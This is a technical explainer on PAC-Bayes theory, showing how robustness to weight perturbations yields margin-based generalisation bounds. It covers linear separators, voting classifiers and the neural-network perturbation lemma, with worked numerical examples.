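# How PAC-Bayes turns robustness to perturbed weights into margin bounds on true error

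## What PAC-Bayes guarantees, and why margins enter

PAC-Bayes theory is a branch of statistical learning theory, which studies how well a rule learned from examples will do on new ones. Its theorems give an upper limit, computable from the training data, on the average error rate of a predictor whose weights carry random noise. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and the limit holds with high probability over the draw of the training examples. "Bayes" refers to the theorems' use of two probability distributions over weights, called the prior and the posterior as in Bayesian statistics. PAC-Bayes margin bounds extend the guarantee to the noise-free predictor that people actually train and use, but a correct training prediction then counts as an error if it is right by too small a margin.

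Much of the recent interest comes from neural networks, which often have more weights than training examples and can fit random labels, yet do well on test data. A bound that grows with the number of weights cannot explain this success. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, start from the fact that linear classifiers already had bounds that depend on the size of the weights and the margin rather than the number of weights.

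### Errors and margins

A classifier with weights w gives each input one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Its training set consists of m labelled examples drawn independently from an unknown distribution. The true error, L_0(w), is the probability that the classifier gets a new example from that distribution wrong. The training error, L̂_0(w), is the share of the m training examples that it gets wrong. We can measure the training error, but we want to know the true error.

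The margin of an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. A positive margin means a correct prediction, and its size measures how far the scores would have to move before the prediction changed. With only two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and a single output, the margin is the label times the output. Here are five training examples with invented scores:

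| Correct class | Cat score | Dog score | Fox score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| cat | 3.1 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| dog | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| fox | 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| dog | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.1 | −1.0 |

Only the last prediction is wrong, so the training error is 1/5. The margin loss at level γ, written L̂_γ on the training set and L_γ on the distribution, is the share of examples whose margin is at most γ. At γ = 0.5 the fox example also counts as a mistake, so the training margin loss is 2/5. At γ = 1 it is 3/5. Raising γ never lowers the loss, and at γ = 0 the margin loss is the ordinary error, with ties counted as mistakes.

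Multiplying the weights of a network's last layer by ten makes every margin ten times larger without changing any prediction. A large margin therefore means little unless it is compared with the size of the weights, and any useful bound must include that comparison.

### From a single predictor to a distribution over predictors

If we fix a predictor before looking at the data, then Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent bounded quantities, gives L_0 ≤ L̂_0 + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)) with probability at least 1 − δ. Training breaks this assumption because it picks the predictor for its low error on the same data. The simplest fix is to make the bound hold for every candidate predictor at once. With M candidates, we let the bound fail with probability at most δ/M for each, which changes ln(1/δ) to ln(M/δ).

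This works well for small M. In *User-friendly Introduction to PAC-Bayes Bounds*, Alquier (2024) applies it to 100 classifiers and 1,000 examples. The best classifier has an error of 0.26 on those examples, and with 95 per cent confidence its true error is below 0.322. The next example uses networks of 100 hidden units whose weights can only be +1 or −1, with 10,000 training images of 100 by 100 pixels. There are 2 to the power 1,000,100 such networks. Even if one of them fits the training data perfectly, the formula bounds its error rate by about 5.9, which is vacuous because an error rate can never exceed 1. (Alquier prints 13.58, apparently an arithmetic slip.)

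The candidates need not share the failure probability equally. Let P be a probability distribution over a countable list of predictors, chosen before seeing the data, and let the bound for predictor f fail with probability at most δP(f). *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection* (McAllester, 2003) explains that choosing f then adds a penalty of ln(1/P(f)), which is smaller for predictors that P made more probable. This does not work for real-valued weights, because a continuous P gives every individual weight vector probability zero and therefore an infinite penalty.

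PAC-Bayes gets round this by bounding the error of a distribution over weights instead of the error of a point. One fixes a prior P without the training data and afterwards chooses a posterior Q, which may depend on the data in any way. The predictor it covers is a randomised one, which draws its weights afresh from Q for each prediction; the literature also calls it a Gibbs or stochastic classifier. Despite its name, Q need not come from Bayes' rule. The cost is now the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P, the average over Q of the log ratio of the two densities:

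KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[ln(Q(v)/P(v))]

This is zero when Q and P coincide and grows as Q puts its mass where P had little.

One case does most of the work in margin bounds. Let Q be the law of w + u, where w is the trained weight vector and u is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and let P be the same Gaussian centred at zero. At the point w + u the normalising constants of the two densities cancel, and the log ratio is

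(‖w + u‖² − ‖u‖²)/(2σ²) = (‖w‖² + 2w·u)/(2σ²)

The noise has mean zero, so the term w·u averages out, and

KL(Q‖P) = ‖w‖²/(2σ²)

The number of weights does not appear in this formula. For a weight vector of norm 10, the formula gives 50 when σ = 1 and 5,000 when σ = 0.1, whether the vector has a hundred coordinates or a hundred million.

### The theorem

Later papers print the PAC-Bayes theorem with slightly different constants. The version to keep in mind is the one that Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro use and credit to McAllester (2003), in *Simplified PAC-Bayesian Margin Bounds*. Fix P without the training data. Then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of m training examples, for every w and every distribution of the noise u,

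E_u[L_0(w + u)] ≤ E_u[L̂_0(w + u)] + 2√( 2(KL(w + u‖P) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1) )

The left side is the average true error of the perturbed predictors. The right side contains their average training error and a complexity term, which shrinks as m grows and rises with the KL divergence. "KL(w + u‖P)" is shorthand for the divergence of the distribution of w + u from P, with w held fixed. The result holds for any loss between 0 and 1, not just zero-one loss, so we can use a margin loss L_γ on both sides, which margin proofs will need.

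There is a tighter version. For two numbers p and q between 0 and 1, define the binary KL divergence, which is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities p and q:

kl(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Maurer (2004), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, proves that for m ≥ 8, with probability at least 1 − δ and again for all Q at once,

kl( E_u[L̂_0(w + u)] ‖ E_u[L_0(w + u)] ) ≤ ( KL(w + u‖P) + ln(2√m/δ) ) / m

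To use the inequality, one measures the training error p and finds the largest q that satisfies it. Earlier versions had ln(2m/δ) in the numerator and m − 1 in the denominator. Maurer calls the improvement over them "not spectacular", though at m = 10,000 it lowers the failure probability of a given bound from 1 in 100 to less than 1 in 10,000.

The square-root form follows from loosening the binary version. Let b be the right-hand side of the binary version. *PAC-Bayes Analysis*, lecture notes by Dekel and Dvijotham (2011), proves that kl(p‖q) ≤ b implies q ≤ p + √(2pb) + 2b. Since p is at most 1, the middle term is at most √(2b). The last term is also at most √(2b) when 2b ≤ 1, and if 2b is larger, the final bound exceeds 1 and holds trivially. Therefore q ≤ p + 2√(2b), which with the older value of b is exactly the theorem above. The same notes also derive a tighter bound, q ≤ p + √(b/2),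 whose complexity term is a quarter the size.

The difference between the square-root and binary bounds is largest when the training error is small. Take m = 50,000, δ = 0.05 and a KL divergence of 50. If the noisy predictors make no training mistakes, the square-root theorem bounds their true error by 10.2 per cent, while the binary version gives 0.12 per cent. At a training error of 5 per cent, the bounds are 15.2 and 6.1 per cent. A larger KL divergence worsens the bound in either version, whatever the constants, but the constants and the choice of version considerably affect its numerical value.

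### What may depend on the data

With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds at once for every w and every distribution of the noise, and so for every posterior Q they define. One can therefore train by any method, inspect the result, try several noise levels around it, and keep the Q with the smallest right-hand side, without a further penalty.

Unlike Q, P must be chosen before seeing the data. If P could depend on the data, one could set it equal to Q, and the KL divergence would be zero. In the running example with m = 50,000, the theorem would then guarantee a true error below 5 per cent for any predictor that had memorised its training set, even if the labels were random. McAllester's 2003 theorem on stochastic model selection assumes no relation between the prior and the distribution behind the data, so a badly chosen prior loosens the bound but never invalidates it.

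The prior must be chosen without using the training data. However, the KL formula ‖w‖²/(2σ²) requires the prior and posterior to have the same σ, and the best σ depends on the trained weights and their margins. The usual remedy is to list K candidate values of σ in advance, with one prior for each, and let each of the K resulting bounds fail with probability δ/K. After training, we can use the σ that gives the best bound. This adds only ln K to the KL divergence in the bound.

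### Why the theorem holds

The proof of the binary version is short. Start with one weight vector v, fixed in advance, and consider the quantity exp(m · kl(L̂_0(v)‖L_0(v))), which is large only if the training set misrepresents v badly. The number of training mistakes follows a binomial distribution. Write out the average over training sets and the unknown true error cancels, leaving

Σ (m choose k) (k/m)^k (1 − k/m)^(m−k), for k from 0 to m

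Each term is the probability that a coin with bias k/m lands heads exactly k times in m tosses. No term exceeds 1, so the sum is at most m + 1, which is the bound Dekel and Dvijotham use. Maurer uses Stirling's formula for factorials to tighten this bound to 2√m, and also shows that the sum is at least √m when the predictor's true error is strictly between 0 and 1.

We next average the same quantity over v drawn from P and call the result Z. Because P does not depend on the data, we can swap the averages over weights and training sets, so the mean of Z is also at most 2√m. This step would fail if the prior depended on the training set. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its mean, then gives Z ≤ 2√m/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. Since Z does not depend on a posterior, the same event can be used for every posterior.

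The posterior comes in through a change of measure. For any function h of the weights,

E_Q[h] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[exp(h)]

To see why, we rewrite the average over P as an average over Q with each point weighted by P/Q, then move the logarithm inside the average, which can only lower the value. Alquier gives the full version, due to Donsker and Varadhan, in which some Q attains equality. We then set h = m · kl(L̂_0(v)‖L_0(v)), so the last term becomes ln Z, which is at most ln(2√m/δ). Binary KL is convex, so its value at the two average errors is no larger than its average value. Dividing by m completes the proof.

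### The gap between the noisy predictor and the fixed one

The bounds above limit the average error of perturbed predictors, which hardly anyone deploys. In *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound*, McAllester (2013) remarks that people use the rule at the centre of Q at test time. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026) still start from the mismatch between the Gibbs predictor and the single deterministic one in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*.

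A low average error under Q does not by itself imply anything about the error at the centre, w. A Gaussian Q gives the exact vector w probability zero, so redefining the predictor at w to be wrong on every input would leave the average unchanged. No reasonable architecture behaves this way, but ruling it out requires some fact about how outputs change with weights, which the PAC-Bayes theorem does not provide.

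Could one not simply let Q put all its mass on w? The average would then be the fixed predictor's own error. But a point mass has no density with respect to a continuous prior, and the KL divergence is infinite by definition. The general Gaussian formula, which Alquier also gives, shows how the cost runs away. If P has standard deviation σ, Q has standard deviation s, and there are N weights, then

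KL(Q‖P) = ‖w‖²/(2σ²) + (N/2)(s²/σ² + ln(σ²/s²) − 1)

The second part is zero when s = σ. As s shrinks towards zero, the logarithm grows without limit, and it is added once for every weight. At s = σ/10, the second part is already about 1.8 per weight, or 1.8 million for a network with a million weights. That is far too large to give a useful bound with 50,000 training examples.

Computers store weights with finite precision, so the set of networks is finite and a point mass on one network has a finite KL divergence from a uniform prior. But this divergence is usually too large to help much. For N weights of b bits each, McAllester's tutorial gives it as bN ln 2, which is about 22 million for a million 32-bit weights. Compression or sparsity can reduce it, but the resulting guarantee then comes from the small number of bits and doesn't involve the margin.

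### Noise against margin

So Q has to stay spread out, and the question becomes how much noise a predictor can bear. A linear classifier with two classes shows the trade-off in closed form. Its output on input x is w·x, and noise in the weights adds u·x, a Gaussian quantity with standard deviation σ‖x‖. For an example with margin γ, the noisy classifier errs when this addition pushes the output past zero, which has probability

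Pr( ε > γ/(σ‖x‖) ), with ε a standard Gaussian

McAllester's tutorial gives the same expression with σ = 1. Only the ratio of the margin to the noise matters. Doubling σ makes mistakes more frequent but reduces the KL divergence to a quarter of its value.

Some numbers make this concrete. Let w have length 10 and every input length 1, let all 50,000 training examples have a margin of exactly 2, and keep δ = 0.05. The square-root theorem then gives:

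| σ | KL divergence | Training error of the noisy classifier | Complexity term | Bound on its true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5 | 0.159 | 0.066 | 0.224 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.023 | 0.102 | 0.124 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 0.00003 | 0.185 | 0.185 |
| 0.1 | 5,000 | 0 (nearly) | 0.896 | 0.896 |
| 0.05 | 20,000 | 0 (nearly) | 1.790 | vacuous |

Each row treats σ as fixed in advance. Choosing the best of the five afterwards would add ln 5, about 1.6, to the KL divergence. Raising σ increases the training error but lowers the KL divergence, so the best bound comes from an intermediate σ. If the margins were 4 instead of 2, with the same ‖w‖, σ = 2 would give the same training error of 0.023, and the KL divergence would be 12.5 instead of 50. In general, the largest σ that keeps the training error at a given level is proportional to γ/‖x‖, and the KL divergence at that σ is proportional to ‖w‖²‖x‖²/γ².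 Multiplying w by ten also multiplies γ by ten, so rescaling w doesn't change this KL divergence.

The results in the table still bound the error of the noisy classifier, but margins also help extend them to the classifier with fixed weights w. If the noise moves every score in the example of the five animal pictures by less than 0.25, the gap between any two scores moves by less than 0.5, so no picture with a margin above 0.5 can become misclassified. The fox, with its margin of 0.2, could. If the same limit on movement holds for unseen inputs, the noisy and fixed classifiers can disagree only where margins are small, and the margin loss already counts those cases as mistakes. Langford and Shawe-Taylor used this kind of stability for linear separators in 2002, and McAllester simplified their bound the following year. Neyshabur and colleagues later turned the argument into a lemma for any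 predictor with real-valued outputs. The lemma requires that, with probability at least one half, the noise moves every output by less than γ/4 on every possible input.

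## The first proofs, for linear separators

The first margin proofs were for linear separators, which are two-class classifiers that predict the sign of w·x. Multiplying w by a positive number doesn't change any prediction, so we can assume w has length 1.

### A cap of separators that agree on the training set

Herbrich and Graepel (2000), in *A PAC-Bayesian Margin Bound for Linear Classifiers*, treat the case in which w classifies every training example correctly. They measure the margin as an angle. Let Γ be the smallest value of y(w·x)/‖x‖ over the training set, where y is the label. Then Γ is the sine of the smallest angle between a training input and the separating plane, and tilting w by less than that angle changes no training prediction. The unit vectors v with w·v > √(1 − Γ²), which form a cap on the unit sphere centred at w, therefore also make no training mistakes.

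The prior is uniform over the whole sphere and the posterior is uniform over the cap. The KL divergence is then ln(1/P(cap)), where P(cap) is the share of the sphere that the cap covers. A majority vote over the cap always agrees with w, which lets Herbrich and Graepel return to the fixed separator at the price of a factor of 2. Their bound for n input dimensions is

L_0(w) ≤ (2/m)( d ln(1/(1 − √(1 − Γ²))) + 2 ln m + ln(1/δ) + 2 ), with d = min(m, n)

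The bound weakens as d grows, because a vector in the cap has to stay close to w in every direction, so the cap's share of the sphere shrinks exponentially with the dimension. If there are at least as many dimensions as examples, d equals m and cancels the 1/m in front. More data then no longer shrinks the main term, and the bound falls below 1 only if Γ is above about 0.92, which means that every training input lies within about 23 degrees of the line through w. Support vector machines, the standard large-margin method, are often in this situation because they work in spaces with far more dimensions than examples.

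### Replacing a vote by a random sample of its members

Other proofs grew out of voting classifiers, which combine many simple classifiers h, each with output +1 or −1:

f(x) = Σ q_h h(x), with weights q_h ≥ 0 that sum to 1

The margin y f(x) lies between −1 and 1. *Boosting the Margin* (Schapire, Freund and colleagues, 1998) describes a letter recognition experiment with boosting, a method that adds members to the vote one at a time. A vote of five decision trees made no training mistakes and had a test error of 8.4 per cent. With 1,000 trees the test error fell to 3.1 per cent, which was puzzling because the training error was already zero. The margins, however, had changed. With five trees, 7.7 per cent of the training examples had a margin below 0.5, and with a hundred trees none did.

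To explain this, they compare the vote with a random sample of its members. Draw N members independently, each with probability q_h, and let g be their unweighted average. On any one input, g(x) is an average of N independent values of ±1 with mean f(x). By Hoeffding's inequality, it overshoots f(x) by more than θ/2 with probability at most e^(−Nθ²/8), and the same goes for undershooting. The proof then uses three margin levels, 0, θ/2 and θ:

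1. Where f is wrong, its margin is at most 0, so g's margin is at most θ/2 except with probability e^(−Nθ²/8).
2. The share of examples on which g's margin is at most θ/2 is nearly the same on the training set as on the distribution. If there are |H| possible members, there are at most |H|^N possible samples g, and a union bound covers them all.
3. On training examples where f's margin exceeds θ, g's margin exceeds θ/2 except with probability e^(−Nθ²/8).

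Together these steps give

L_0(f) ≤ L̂_θ(f) + 2e^(−Nθ²/8) + √( ln(N(N + 1)²|H|^N/δ) / (2m) )

A larger N makes g a closer approximation of f but increases the number of possible approximations. The bound does not depend on the number of classifiers in the vote, so a vote of 1,000 trees can have as good a bound as a vote of five. Schapire and colleagues concede that the bound becomes meaningful only with tens of thousands of examples.

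Langford, Seeger and Megiddo (2001), in *An Improved Predictive Accuracy Bound for Averaging Classifiers*, change only the middle step, as Langford and Seeger did in a technical report that year. They treat the voting weights as a posterior Q over the members, choose a prior P, and replace the union bound with a PAC-Bayes theorem. Drawing N members independently multiplies the KL divergence by N, so N·KL(Q‖P) replaces N ln|H|. With a uniform prior, a vote spread evenly over half of all possible members has a KL divergence of only ln 2.

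The PAC-Bayes bound can be much tighter than the union bound. With a million possible members, 10,000 examples, θ = 1/2, δ = 0.01, and N set by each paper's own formula, the union-bound version adds 0.35 to the training margin loss, while the PAC-Bayes version adds 0.11 for a vote spread over half the members. Langford and colleagues expect no significant improvement for a vote concentrated on about as many members as there are examples, or fewer.

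### A posterior that differs from the prior in one direction

The voting bounds suit weights whose absolute values have a bounded sum. Langford and Shawe-Taylor (2002), in *PAC-Bayes & Margins*, use Euclidean lengths, as Herbrich and Graepel did, but their bound does not depend on the dimension. We assume that every input has length at most 1; for longer inputs, γ/‖x‖ replaces γ.

The prior P is a standard Gaussian in every direction. Up to scale, it is the only prior that is unchanged by any rotation and also has independent coordinates. We can therefore rotate the axes so that one points along w without changing the prior, even though w depends on the data.

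The posterior Q is the distribution of a random weight vector v that follows the prior in every direction perpendicular to w. The component of v along w follows a standard Gaussian restricted to values of at least μ, for some positive μ. The posterior density along w is therefore zero below μ and equals the prior density divided by F̄(μ) above it, where F̄(μ) is the probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds μ.

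Since the coordinates are independent, their KL divergences add up. The perpendicular ones contribute nothing, because prior and posterior coincide there. Along w, the log ratio of the densities equals ln(1/F̄(μ)) wherever Q has any mass. So

KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/F̄(μ)) ≈ μ²/2 + ln(μ√(2π)) for large μ

This has the same form as Herbrich and Graepel's KL divergence. In both cases the posterior is the prior restricted to a region, so the KL divergence is the log of one over the region's prior probability. But their region is a cap, which confines v in all directions, while the region here is everything on one side of a plane, which has Gaussian probability F̄(μ) in any number of dimensions.

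The next step is to count the mistakes that the noise adds. Take a training example on which w has a margin above γ. Split the input x into its part along w and a remainder of length r ≤ 1. Then

y(v·x) = v_w · y(w·x) + y · v_r · r

where v_w is the component of v along w and v_r is its component in the direction of the remainder. Since v_w is at least μ, the first term is more than μγ. The second is Gaussian noise with standard deviation r. The random separator errs only if this noise falls below −μγ, which happens with probability at most F̄(μγ). The other n − 2 components of v have no effect on this example. They add neither noise to its output nor anything to the KL divergence, and that is why the dimension drops out.

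Call the added error ε, so that μ = F̄⁻¹(ε)/γ, and count every example with a margin of at most γ as a certain mistake. The randomised predictor then has a training error of at most L̂_γ(w) + ε. The binary form of the PAC-Bayes theorem, with the older constant, gives

kl( L̂_γ(w) + ε ‖ E_v[L_0(v)] ) ≤ ( ln(1/F̄(F̄⁻¹(ε)/γ)) + ln((m + 1)/δ) ) / m

It holds for all w, γ and ε at once, because the PAC-Bayes theorem covers every posterior.

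Their numerical example has γ = 0.25 and no training margins below that. They set μγ = 3, which makes ε about 0.001, and treat it as zero. Then μ = 12, and the KL divergence is 72 + ln(12√(2π)), or 75.4. For a training error of zero, the binary KL divergence kl(0‖q) = −ln(1 − q) is at least q, so the bound on the true error is

(75.4 + ln((m + 1)/δ)) / m

Langford and Shawe-Taylor report that this bound drops below 1 at around 100 examples and below 0.5 at around 200. They do not give δ, but with δ = 0.05 the formula yields 0.83 at m = 100 and 0.42 at m = 200. Keeping ε at its true value and solving the binary inequality exactly lowers these to 0.57 and 0.35. A few hundred examples are therefore just enough to bring the bound below 0.5, the error of random guessing. The main part of the KL divergence is 9/(2γ²), so halving the margin requires about four times as much data.

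The paper also contains a sharper theorem that uses each example's own margin instead of a single γ. Its proof has a gap because it replaces v_w by its smallest possible value μ, which is the worst case for an example that w classifies correctly but the best case for one that it misclassifies. The theorem above avoids this problem because it already counts misclassified examples as certain mistakes. Langford's web page *prediction bounds* mentions "a small bug" in the paper without describing it, and this gap is probably that bug.

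The same page points to a repair in the later *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005), which uses an ordinary Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation 1 along w. Up to scale, this is the distribution of w + u, with μ = ‖w‖/σ. The KL divergence is therefore μ²/2, and an example with normalised margin Γ_i is misclassified with probability exactly F̄(μΓ_i), whether Γ_i is positive or negative. The change closes the gap and also slightly lowers the KL divergence, from 75.4 to 72 at μ = 12.

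Langford computed this bound for support vector machines on eight data sets of 145 to 1,428 examples. He found it tight enough to be informative but looser than a bound from held-out test data. He also warned that the bound applies to the random separator, not to the support vector machine itself.

### Back to the fixed separator by majority vote

Langford and Shawe-Taylor give two ways to get from the random separator to w. The simpler one is the argument that Herbrich and Graepel used for their cap. Fix an input x and pair each v with its mirror image v′, which has the opposite sign in the direction of the remainder of x and is otherwise identical. The posterior gives v and v′ equal density. Adding their outputs cancels the noise:

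v·x + v′·x = 2v_w(w·x)

Since v_w is positive, the sum has the same sign as w·x, so v and v′ cannot both disagree with w. At least half of the posterior therefore agrees with w on every input. Whenever w is wrong, at least half of the posterior is wrong with it, and

L_0(w) ≤ 2E_v[L_0(v)]

This step requires no condition on the margins of unseen examples. In the example with γ = 0.25, the exact version of the bound for the fixed separator now falls below 1 at 122 examples and below 0.5 at about 300.

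However, the factor of 2 also applies to the training error. If a tenth of the training examples have margins of at most γ, the bound on the true error cannot fall below 20 per cent, however large m becomes. Langford's tutorial considers dropping the factor and using the random separator's bound for w. That requires the majority vote to be no worse than the random separator, which Langford says "is not true in general, but may be true in practice".

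### Back to the fixed separator through three margins

The alternative is Theorem 4.3 of *PAC-Bayes & Margins*, which compares margins at levels γ, γ/2 and 0, much as Schapire and colleagues did for voting classifiers. The published proof is only a sketch, but we can fill in its steps.

Let t = F̄⁻¹(ε), so that a standard Gaussian exceeds t with probability ε, and let μ = 2t/γ, twice the earlier value. We say v fails on an example if y(v·x) ≤ t, which is stricter than counting only errors.

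If w has a margin above γ on a training example, the part of y(v·x) along w is more than μγ = 2t, so v fails only if the noise subtracts at least t, which has probability at most ε. Even if v always fails on the other training examples, its average failure rate on the training set is at most L̂_γ(w) + ε.

Failure at level t is a loss of 0 or 1, so the PAC-Bayes theorem bounds the average failure rate of v on the distribution.

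Now consider a fresh example that w gets wrong. There y(w·x) is at most 0, so the part of y(v·x) along w cannot be positive. Only the noise can lift the total above t, again with probability at most ε. So v fails with probability at least 1 − ε on every example that w gets wrong, and its average failure rate on the distribution is at least (1 − ε)L_0(w), which is at least L_0(w) − ε. Putting this together,

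kl( L̂_γ(w) + ε ‖ L_0(w) − ε ) ≤ ( ln(1/F̄(2F̄⁻¹(ε)/γ)) + 2 ln((m + 1)/δ) ) / m

Dividing v by μ shows the three margins. The component of v along w is then at least 1, on the same scale as w, and the level t becomes t/μ = γ/2. The proof gives up half of the margin in going from w to v on the training set, and the other half in going from v back to w on the distribution.

The factor of 2 in front of the last logarithm comes from a detail that McAllester pointed out to Langford and Shawe-Taylor. A PAC-Bayes theorem requires a loss function chosen before seeing the data. On the rescaled v, the level γ/2 changes with γ, so one application of the theorem does not cover every γ. Langford and Shawe-Taylor therefore use a grid of values spaced 1/m apart, which works like the list of candidate values for σ and adds ln(m + 1) to the numerator. Rounding a γ between two grid values down to the lower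 one, γ′, cannot raise the training margin loss, but γ′ must then replace γ inside F̄. The printed formula omits this replacement. The effect is small: at γ = 0.25, t = 3 and m = 10,000, rounding adds at most 0.23 to a KL divergence of 292.

Without the rescaling, the level is t, which depends on ε but not on γ. If we choose ε in advance, a single application of the theorem therefore covers all margins, with no grid over γ. To choose ε after seeing the data, we need a grid over ε. Multiples of 1/m suffice, and the second logarithm in the theorem is large enough to account for them. *On Margins and Derandomisation in PAC-Bayes* (Biggs and Guedj, 2021) fixes the allowance ε at 1/m in advance and so needs no grid.

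Which way back is better depends on how many training examples have small margins. The table shows the bounds on L_0(w) for γ = 0.25, m = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and t = 3:

| Training margin loss | Majority vote | Three margins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6% | 3.8% |
| 1% | 6.3% | 6.2% |
| 10% | 29.2% | 19.5% |

Doubling μ makes the KL divergence about four times as large, while the majority vote only doubles the final bound. The vote therefore gives a tighter bound when there are no small margins. Its bound becomes the looser one when the training margin loss passes about 1 per cent in this example, because doubling that loss then adds more to the bound than the extra KL divergence does. Langford and Shawe-Taylor expected that a single theorem would do well in both situations.

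The mirror images cancel because the output is linear in the weights. In a network with several layers, the noisy copies may not average out to the unperturbed network, and their majority vote may disagree with it. But the three-margin argument only requires the noise to change an output by less than half the margin with high probability, which is also possible for a nonlinear network.

### McAllester's explicit bound

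Theorem 4.3 is awkward to compare with other results because its formula does not show how the bound depends on m and γ. Computing the bound is numerically easy, but one has to solve for the largest L_0(w) that satisfies the inequality at each ε, then find the ε that minimises it. McAllester called this form of the bound variational, and in *Simplified PAC-Bayesian Margin Bounds* he solved the minimisation explicitly.

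The constants in his theorem, as Biggs and Guedj restate it, match the following calculation. Use the ordinary Gaussian with mean μ along w, whose KL divergence is μ²/2. The noise exceeds half the margin, μγ/2 on this scale, with probability at most e^(−μ²γ²/8). Raising μ reduces this probability but increases the KL divergence per example, μ²/(2m). Setting the derivative of their sum to zero gives

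ε = 4/(mγ²) and μ² = (8/γ²) ln(mγ²/4)

so the KL divergence is (4/γ²) ln(mγ²/4). At m = 10,000 and γ = 0.25, that means an added error of 0.0064 and a KL divergence of 323. Up to constants, the resulting bound is

L_0(w) ≤ L̂_γ(w) + O( ln m/(mγ²) + √( L̂_γ(w) · ln m/(mγ²) ) + √( (ln m + ln(1/δ))/m ) )

When many training examples have small margins, the middle term dominates and shrinks roughly as 1/√m, but when few do, the part of the bound that involves γ shrinks almost as fast as 1/m.

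McAllester's purpose was to compare this with earlier bounds based on the fat-shattering dimension. At scale γ, that is the size of the largest set of inputs that a class of predictors can label in every possible way with a margin of at least γ. For linear separators and inputs of length at most 1, it is no more than 1/γ², whatever the number of dimensions. Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor had used it in 1998 to prove a bound for separators without margin errors, which Biggs and Guedj give with its constants:

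L_0(w) ≤ (1/m)( (256/γ²) ln(emγ²/16) ln(32m) + 2 ln(8m/δ) )

At γ = 0.25 and δ = 0.05, this formula needs about 600,000 examples to fall below 1, while Langford and Shawe-Taylor's bound with the majority vote needs 122. Most of the difference comes from the constant 256 and the extra factor of ln(32m). A 2002 bound by Bartlett and Mendelson is tighter than this formula but still loose. It uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of predictors can fit random labels. With 10,000 examples and no margin errors, it gives 0.87, while the majority-vote bound gives 0.026. McAllester concluded that the PAC-Bayes bounds were significantly tighter.

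The last term of McAllester's explicit formula does not depend on the margin and remains even when there are no margin errors, so for a fixed γ the bound shrinks no faster than √(ln m/m). The fat-shattering bound shrinks as (ln m)²/m, which is eventually much smaller. Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen pointed out in 2020 that, without margin errors, McAllester's bound is weaker than the fat-shattering bound for all but very tiny margins. Langford and Shawe-Taylor's implicit inequality has no such term. Later PAC-Bayes proofs reach an explicit rate of ln m/(mγ²), and a lower bound shows that this order is the best possible.

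## The general lemma and its proof

The three-margin argument for linear separators relies on noise that rarely moves an output by as much as half the margin. Neyshabur and colleagues made this property an assumption, which gave them a lemma for any kind of predictor. They posted it in 2017 and published it at ICLR in 2018.

### The statement

Let f_w(x)[j] be the score that a predictor with weights w gives to class j on input x. Choose a prior P without the training data, and fix a margin γ > 0 and a failure probability δ. Then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of m training examples, for every w and every random perturbation u that satisfies

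Pr_u( |f_{w+u}(x)[j] − f_w(x)[j]| < γ/4 for every input x and every class j ) ≥ 1/2

we have

L_0(f_w) ≤ L̂_γ(f_w) + 4√( (KL(w + u‖P) + ln(6m/δ)) / (m − 1) )

The first inequality is the perturbation condition. It covers every input the predictor could receive, such as all vectors of length at most B, not just the training inputs. The noise can have any distribution.

The noise exists only in the proof. Both losses in the result belong to the fixed predictor, so nobody has to run a perturbed one. Using the lemma means counting the training examples on which w has a margin of at most γ, computing a KL divergence, and proving that the perturbation condition holds. Testing random perturbations on a test set would not prove it, because the condition concerns all inputs. Proving the condition requires an inequality about the model, which Neyshabur and colleagues derive for ReLU networks from the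 spectral norms of the layers.

The lemma "holds generally for any real-valued predictor" and assumes nothing about layers or linearity. Many later papers use it. *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Generalization Bounds for Graph Neural Networks* (Liao, Urtasun and Zemel, 2020) applies it to networks that classify graphs, such as protein structures. *Topology-Aware PAC-Bayesian Generalization Analysis for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) also builds on it, and *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) uses the same one-half condition for a model that ranks the judgements of language models by confidence. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (Yi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) still starts from the lemma with its original constants.

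### The proof

Write Q for the distribution of w + u, and q for its density.

1. Remove the harmful noise. Let S be the set of weight vectors v whose scores differ from those of w by less than γ/4, for every input and every class. By the perturbation condition, Q gives S a probability Z of at least 1/2. Let the restricted posterior Q̃ have density q(v)/Z for v in S and zero elsewhere. One could sample from Q̃ by drawing from Q again and again until a draw lands in S.

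2. Bound the change in the margin. Take any v in S and any example. The score of the correct class differs between v and w by less than γ/4. The same is true of every other class, and therefore of the highest score among the other classes, even if v and w have different runners-up. The margin is the difference between these two quantities, so it changes by less than γ/2.

3. Compare the losses. If w misclassifies an example, its margin there is at most 0, so the margin of v is below γ/2. Hence L_0(f_w) ≤ L_{γ/2}(f_v). If v has a margin of at most γ/2 on a training example, then w has a margin below γ. Hence L̂_{γ/2}(f_v) ≤ L̂_γ(f_w).

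4. Apply the PAC-Bayes theorem to Q̃, using the margin loss at level γ/2. Together with the two comparisons, this gives

   L_0(f_w) ≤ E_{v∼Q̃}[L_{γ/2}(f_v)]
   ≤ E_{v∼Q̃}[L̂_{γ/2}(f_v)] + 2√( 2(KL(Q̃‖P) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1) )
   ≤ L̂_γ(f_w) + 2√( 2(KL(Q̃‖P) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1) )

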